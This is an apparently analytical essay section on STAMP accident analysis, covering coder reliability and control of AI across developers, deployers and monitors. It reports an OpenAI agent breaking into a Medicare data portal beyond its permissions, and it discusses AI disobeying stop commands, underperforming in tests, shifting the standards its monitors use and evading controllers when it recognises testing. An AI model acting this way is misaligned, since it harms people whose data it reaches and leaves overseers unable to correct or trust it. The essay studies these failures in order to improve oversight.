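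Each of the first two percentages comes from a single pair of studies, so both could easily reflect the particular authors. Both also depend on someone's judgement of whether two differently worded factors are the same. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), an earlier version of the comparison, reported overlaps of 61% and 31% for what appear to be the same four analyses.

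Combining these results gives a rough idea of agreement over the whole procedure. If 65% of factors appear in both analyses, 61% of those go on the same link, and 56% of those receive the same flaw, then two coders agree completely on

0.65 × 0.61 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22,

or about two factors in nine. The figures come from different accidents and measures, and coders who agree on the link may be more likely to agree on the flaw, so the true number could be considerably higher. But it would probably still be well below what either experiment suggests alone.

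A favourable result for HFACS, the classification of human error that Harris and Li extended, has the same limitation. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, found it reliable when 125 safety professionals classified 95 factors after a two-day workshop. The researchers had extracted the factors, choosing five for each of the system's 19 categories. Factors chosen to represent a category are probably easier to classify than those that happen to appear in a report. The participants also had more training in one method than Hulme's participants had in three, so the result does not show that HFACS is more reliable than CAST.

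Coders who agree may share the same mistake, so agreement does not show that their coding is correct. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, therefore tested validity by comparing participants' analyses with an expert's. CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet achieved similar, moderate results, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. Another expert might have produced a different analysis for comparison, but the result is still discouraging for an organisation that expects briefly trained staff to reproduce what a specialist would find.

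### Measurement or prompt

One response is that STAMP's categories were never meant for measurement, and many users treat them as prompts. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a control-loop diagram annotated with possible causes to guide analysts. Puisa and colleagues likewise used the standard control flaws to decide what to ask next about each accident, before they counted anything. One coder might classify the unmarked filter cover on the *Le Boreal* as missing feedback and another as a design error, but both would recommend marking it.

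Harris and Li report a related complaint from critics of HFACS, that it merely categorises accidents without analysing them. An analyst who has chosen a label may feel that the work is done. Harris and Li reply that detailed accounts of single accidents cannot be combined to reveal wider problems without a general scheme. This seems right, but if the scheme is justified as a way of measuring, its users should also show that coders agree.

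Random coding errors can distort the proportions of flaws even in a large database. Suppose that 80% of flaws truly concern control and 20% concern feedback, and that coders put 30% of each kind in the wrong category. The database will show 62% control flaws and 38% feedback flaws, nearly double the true share of feedback flaws. Two such coders would agree 58% of the time if their errors were independent, which is close to the hit rate for classifying flaws in the Uber experiment. That scheme had more than two categories, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that small differences between categories are not very reliable.

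Anyone counting flaws can reduce the problem of coder disagreement by using broad categories, having two people code a sample of reports, and publishing how often they agreed. Marking what the official conclusions left out, as Puisa and colleagues did, is also worthwhile because it lets readers recalculate the totals without most of the coders' own inferences.

Hulme and colleagues think CAST's reliability matters because an organisation may base safety measures on a single analysis. They accept that CAST is mainly a way of modelling how the parts of a system interact, and that readers may judge it by different standards from a measuring instrument. They don't think pooling several unreliable analyses is enough, since it adds false alarms as well as real findings. Their concern is strongest where the organisation will act on every finding. If the analysts only want questions to investigate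 further, a false alarm wastes some of their time, which may be much less harmful than missing a question.

The prompt view would be most convincing if analysts who chose different labels still recommended the same changes. The *Sewol* comparison only partly supports it. STAMP led to recommendations at more levels of the system than AcciMap did, as a good set of prompts should. But Filho and colleagues also found that each study's recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge, so the analysts disagreed about more than labels.

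## Oversight of AI shared by developers, deployers and automated systems

To sort AI incidents by control flaw, an analyst first needs a control structure, which for AI usually spans more than one company. One company trains a model, another uses it, and both may run programs that check its output.

### Who commands and who reports

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, to assess loan applications. The *developer* is the company that built the agent, and the bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. A loan officer supervises the agent. An automated monitor, often another AI model, reads a record of what the agent does and can flag or block an action. In simplified form, the control structure is:

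| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Developer and deployer | Rules, orders to correct or withdraw a system, fines | Incident reports, documentation, inspections |
| Developer | AI agent | Training, updates, limits on use | Test results, usage records, reports from the deployer |
| Deployer | Loan officer and AI agent | Staffing, permissions, suspension | Officer's reports, logs, complaints |
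| Loan officer | AI agent | Approving, correcting or stopping a decision | Agent's output, monitor's alerts |
| Automated monitor | AI agent | Blocking or flagging an action | Record of the agent's actions |
| AI agent | Loan applications | Requests for documents, decisions on loans | Applicants' data and replies |

Four controllers act on the agent, and each has different information. The loan officer sees individual applications but may know little about how the developer trained the agent. The developer knows this but may not learn how the agent treats this bank's customers unless the bank reports it. If the developer updates the agent overnight, the loan officer's process model may be out of date by morning, even though nobody at the bank has changed anything.

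### One model as process, controller and monitor

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. The bank's agent is both, and so is the loan officer. AI systems increasingly have a third role, monitoring other AI systems.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a typical developer of advanced AI that uses its own model to write code. The paper's most detailed control structure has fifteen controllers: six people or teams, four pieces of security infrastructure and five AI systems. One AI system monitors the coding agent, a second filters out most of the monitor's alarms before a person sees any, and a third reviews the code. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis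 for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a system in which one monitor is a second copy of the agent.

Using related models in several roles can weaken the checks, because a monitor that shares the agent's blind spots will tend to miss the agent's mistakes. The agent can also gradually change the standard by which others judge it. Carlucci and colleagues explain that as a coding agent adds code, tests and documentation, reviewers and monitors come to use that material to decide what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should reveal the bias may eventually contain it, even if no single change was bad enough for a reviewer to reject.

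The class of a flaw again depends on which control loop is being analyzed. If the bank's monitor clears a dangerous action, that is a wrong decision in the monitor's own loop and false feedback in the loan officer's loop.

### Shutdown commands that come too late

Mylius, Barrett and colleagues, and Carlucci and colleagues all applied STAMP to the control of advanced AI and found ways the command to stop the AI could come too late or not at all.

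Mylius analysed an agent that does research inside an AI company, with access to secret code and the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The control structure includes the agent, its user, several automated checks, a human auditor and a team that maintains the safeguards. Mylius listed 18 hazards, focused on the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

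In one of these scenarios, the safeguards team detects an attempt to send data out but delays shutting the agent down. The company wants the research finished, and the team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers and believes closer monitoring will be enough. The feedback works, but the team has a mistaken process model and a responsibility without matching authority. A better detector would not correct either flaw.

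In another scenario, a program sends a command to reset the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact. Nothing checks the result, so the program continues as if the reset had worked. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they relied on a light that showed only that the relief valve had been commanded to close.

Barrett and colleagues examined a simpler loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and listed how the AI's characteristics could lead to a loss of control. An organisation may depend on the AI so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Managers may relax a safeguard after a period without accidents, although they may only have been lucky. The AI may also disobey a command because obeying would make the system less safe. An investigator would then have to decide whether the flaw was the disobedience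 or the command.

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the structure to three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent. In one unsafe control action from the analysis, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the approval procedure took too long or the warning was waiting in a queue.

The public documents they used suggest that a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. If the agent goes straight on to its next task and acts every ten seconds, it will have taken another 180 actions by then. If monitoring starts only when a task ends, a reviewer would see an error from the first minute of an eight-hour task about eight and a half hours after it happened. The company may already have accepted the code by then, since it does not necessarily wait for the monitor's result.

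Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint that is more useful than a faster off switch, which would save very little of this time. If the agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem, the company must slow it down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. The company then loses some of the speed for which it presumably adopted the agent, so managers may be tempted to apply the rule only to changes they already consider risky.

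### Safeguards that fall behind the model

Carlucci and colleagues also set the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A violation would often be a case of what Leplat calls asynchronous evolution, though they do not use the term, because the model has changed and its safeguards have not. In their clearest example, a company upgrades its coding agent overnight while the monitors remain calibrated to the previous version.

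The constraint is hard to satisfy because it refers to a model's "actual" capabilities, which developers estimate from tests that can miss something. Barrett and colleagues class a wrong estimate as a mistaken process model, which may arise because unexpected capabilities emerge or because the model performs worse in tests than it is able to. A developer could therefore match its safeguards to every test result and still violate the constraint.

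The constraint is easier to apply as a rule about order, like the rule that water must flow before catalyst enters the reactor. The developer would test the new model, adjust the safeguards, and only then give the model access to anything important. If the order fails, Carlucci and colleagues also require the developer to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover.

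A rule about order does not help with gradual change. Carlucci and colleagues studied such change using FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. In one pattern they describe, staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together and may all miss the same problem.

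As use of a system grows, a safeguard can weaken without anyone deciding to change it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported that people review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. If the number of sessions doubles and reviews don't increase, the share that people see falls by half.

### Commands that nobody is named to give

The third method that Carlucci and colleagues used, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), looks for gaps in a written description of a planned system. AI developers do not publish such descriptions, so the researchers wrote one for a typical developer, based on companies' safety frameworks and reports and on current laws. They then looked for commands without a controller and found four:

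- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of the model
- pausing or restricting the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

They also found that the documents name an executive who may allow temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to reduce its use. This asymmetry is less clear than they suggest, because their own table of control actions lists the same executive as making decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Their finding that nobody is publicly responsible for the pause itself is better supported.

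Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so. An employee could find out by asking, but a regulator or a deployer often could not. The omission is most surprising for risk assessments and incident reports, because SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, requires both.

### How far anyone has tested these analyses

None of the three examined a real deployment with a developer's own data. Mylius took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). Mylius used STPA to find causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit, but the sketch was not meant to be complete. Mylius does not claim that another systematic method would have missed them.

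Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chats for bomb threats. They found the list straightforward to apply but did not compare it with any other method. They also left out regulation, AI controllers and interactions between several AI agents. Their results therefore provide little evidence about problems caused by sharing oversight among several organisations and machines.

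Carlucci and colleagues come closest to a comparison, because they applied three methods to one system.

| Method | What the researchers looked for | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Gaps in the published arrangements | Commands and policies without a named owner |
| STPA | Ways in which commands could be unsafe | Late shutdowns, delayed feedback |
| FRAM | Harm from normal variation in everyday work | Safeguards that weaken together, monitors that suit an older model |

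The results differ largely because the researchers looked for different things, so the results do not show which method is best. Carlucci and colleagues rejected several older methods, including HAZOP and fault trees, on theoretical grounds without trying them. A language model generated the loss scenarios for their STPA, and a second copy sorted them into groups. The researchers recommend treating the results as candidates, not a complete list. It is somewhat reassuring that they discarded two of their FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

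A developer could test many of the findings fairly easily. It could measure how long people take to act on alerts, count the exceptions to its permission rules, and check whether both numbers are rising. Outsiders cannot do this without the developer's cooperation.

### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns many of the links in the control structure. It calls the developer of an AI system the *provider*. Its most detailed duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's agent.

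These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the law that amended the Act on 27 July 2026, says they now begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the December 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The bans on certain practices, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models already apply. Providers and deployers must also already support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amendment weakened that duty.

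Once the high-risk duties begin, providers and deployers will share responsibility for human oversight. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider builds the technical means for oversight into the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This fits STAMP's principle that a responsibility needs matching authority. The case of the Zurich air traffic controller, who was working at two workstations, shows why support also matters.

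The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs it controls. A bank that reaches its agent through the developer's servers may control very few of them.

Monitoring is an *overlap area*, because the deployer must monitor the system in use while the developer monitors how its systems perform after sale. Responsibility can diffuse between them, as it does between two inspectors, if each expects the other to notice a problem first. The bank may assume that the developer, which has records from many customers, would detect a bias against certain applicants, while the developer may assume that the bank would detect it because the bank knows who repaid their loans.

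The Act reduces this danger by specifying what a deployer must do when it finds a problem. If the bank has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the agent and promptly inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists what counts as serious, including a death, serious damage to property and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the bank cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the bank, so someone remains responsible. But these rules take effect only once the bank or the provider has noticed a problem.

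A *boundary area* can arise when a deployer becomes a provider. Under Article 25, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, for example by explaining the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

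Suppose a developer sells a general writing assistant and forbids high-risk uses, but a bank adapts it to assess loans. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the bank now has a provider's duties. The developer may know that the assistant makes mistakes with figures, but this part of the article does not require it to tell the bank, and the bank may not know what to ask. Another paragraph of the article requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on what information the provider needs. Such an agreement might get the bank that information, though a developer that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

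The exception is fair to the developer, which should not have to support a use it prohibited. It may also discourage banks from adapting unsuitable products. But the loan applicants had no part in the bank's decision, and warning the bank about a known fault could protect them with little effort from the developer.

### Outside auditors as a source of feedback

Regulators and deployers depend on developers for most of what they know about a model. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers publish summary figures about their safeguards and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, because some of the details could help an attacker. The auditor could be a national AI safety institute or another organisation under contract.

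The second level would let outsiders see how well the safeguards work in practice, which they cannot learn from published safety frameworks. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to update the figures periodically, because a single assessment could miss safeguards that weaken over time.

Mylius treats requests from outside a company as control actions and the company's answers as feedback. On that view, an auditor acts as an additional sensor inside the developer. Regulators and deployers would benefit only from what the auditor could pass on, and limits on publication would correspond to familiar feedback flaws, since redactions make feedback incomplete and delays make it late. Both may be justified, for example while the developer is still repairing a security weakness, and readers can allow for a redaction if the report marks it. They would find it harder to allow for a subject that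 the auditor never had permission to examine, because nothing in the report shows that it is missing.

Somebody also has to act on what an auditor finds. A regulator may be able to order a developer to fix a weakness, but a private auditor without such powers could only report it. If one auditor worked with several developers, it could compare them, but a problem its methods tend to miss could go unnoticed at every one.

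### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

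| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

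None of the accounts of the breach uses STAMP's classes, so any classification is an interpretation. The breach probably fits best as a case of late feedback across organisations, with a different cause for each part of the delay.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach. It had records of what the agent did, but found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Services Australia's systems apparently did not detect the breach either, since its staff learned of it from OpenAI's email.

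OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. The delay meant late feedback for Services Australia. It also shows a flawed control algorithm at OpenAI, because a rule to investigate first and report afterwards leaves another organisation with a vulnerability it doesn't know about. OpenAI could instead have sent a short warning in August and a full report later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

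The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent its warning to a general email address, as *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) also reports. Services Australia kept this address for tip-offs from the public and checked it once a day. Staff needed some of the remaining time to establish whether the warning was genuine. But according to Bot Mutiny, the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

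Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach. The complaint is fair, but a prompt email would have removed less than a third of the delay, and earlier detection could have saved more time. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and every other step had taken just as long, the news would still have reached the prime minister's office 63 days after the breach.

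One could also classify the case as a boundary problem. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer, so presumably no contract specified whom to warn or how quickly. The reporting duties in Article 26 of the EU AI Act would not have filled this gap, because they cover reports among deployers, providers and authorities and do not mention the owner of a system that an AI agent has broken into. SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. It is unclear whether this breach would qualify, and a report in California would not necessarily have reached Australia. An agreed contact and a deadline for a first warning could have shortened the second and third parts of the delay, but not the first.

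### Whether a learned system has an algorithm and a process model

STAMP explains what a controller does by its control algorithm and its process model. Engineers wrote the rules and variables in an aircraft's autobrake, so an analyst can at least try to read them. A neural network's behavior comes instead from training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network performs well. The network may have no identifiable part that represents whether the aircraft is on the ground. An analyst who attributes a "mistaken process model" to an AI agent may therefore be describing something the agent does not have.

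*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none looked inside the learned component. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because a failure may originate in the data, the training or the design of the network. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development and for individual layers of the network. They demonstrated it on an emergency braking system controlled by a learned program.

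The development loops are easy to justify because the people who collect the data and decide what the training should reward are controllers in the ordinary sense. The loops inside the network are harder to justify. An analyst can call a layer's output a command without showing that the layer follows an identifiable rule or has an internal model of the road.

Defenders of STAMP can reply that its models are functional. They describe which commands each component can give, what information it receives and which constraints it must respect. Mylius argues that STPA can find hazards at this level while the inner workings of AI models remain a separate field of research. Barrett and colleagues add that people also have very large neural networks that nobody can fully inspect, and STAMP has always included people. They acknowledge that AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on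 which it could deceive.

This reply is convincing for most of the flaws in shared oversight. An analyst can find that the team responsible for a shutdown lacks authority, or that OpenAI took weeks to warn Services Australia, without looking inside a neural network. Many of the important process models are also people's, such as the loan officer's beliefs about what the bank's agent can do.

The reply does not help an analyst distinguish a bad algorithm from a false process model inside the AI itself. Investigators can ask an AI agent what it believed at the time, as they would ask a person, but its answer may not describe what produced its behaviour.

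Investigators can test the agent's behaviour instead. The usual way to separate the two flaws is to ask whether the controller would have acted safely if it had known the true state of the process, and with an AI agent, investigators can often try this. Suppose an agent has deleted a database that a company was still using. Investigators could repeat the task 100 times with the original information and 100 times with an added statement that the database is in use. If the agent deletes the database 90 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, better information would probably prevent most such accidents. If the numbers are about the same, the investigators should look at the agent's instructions and training. The test works even if investigators cannot identify a process model inside the network, but the added statement might both correct the agent's belief and suggest that somebody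 cares about the database.

The hardest case for the functional approach is an AI that anticipates what its controllers will do and acts to avoid their control. Such an AI might also behave differently in the repeated task if it recognised that it was being tested. Carlucci and colleagues warn that FRAM does not cover this situation, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether a framework based on STAMP can apply to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that the analysis could still be worthwhile, because if designers found that no control structure would be effective, they would have a reason not to build the system.
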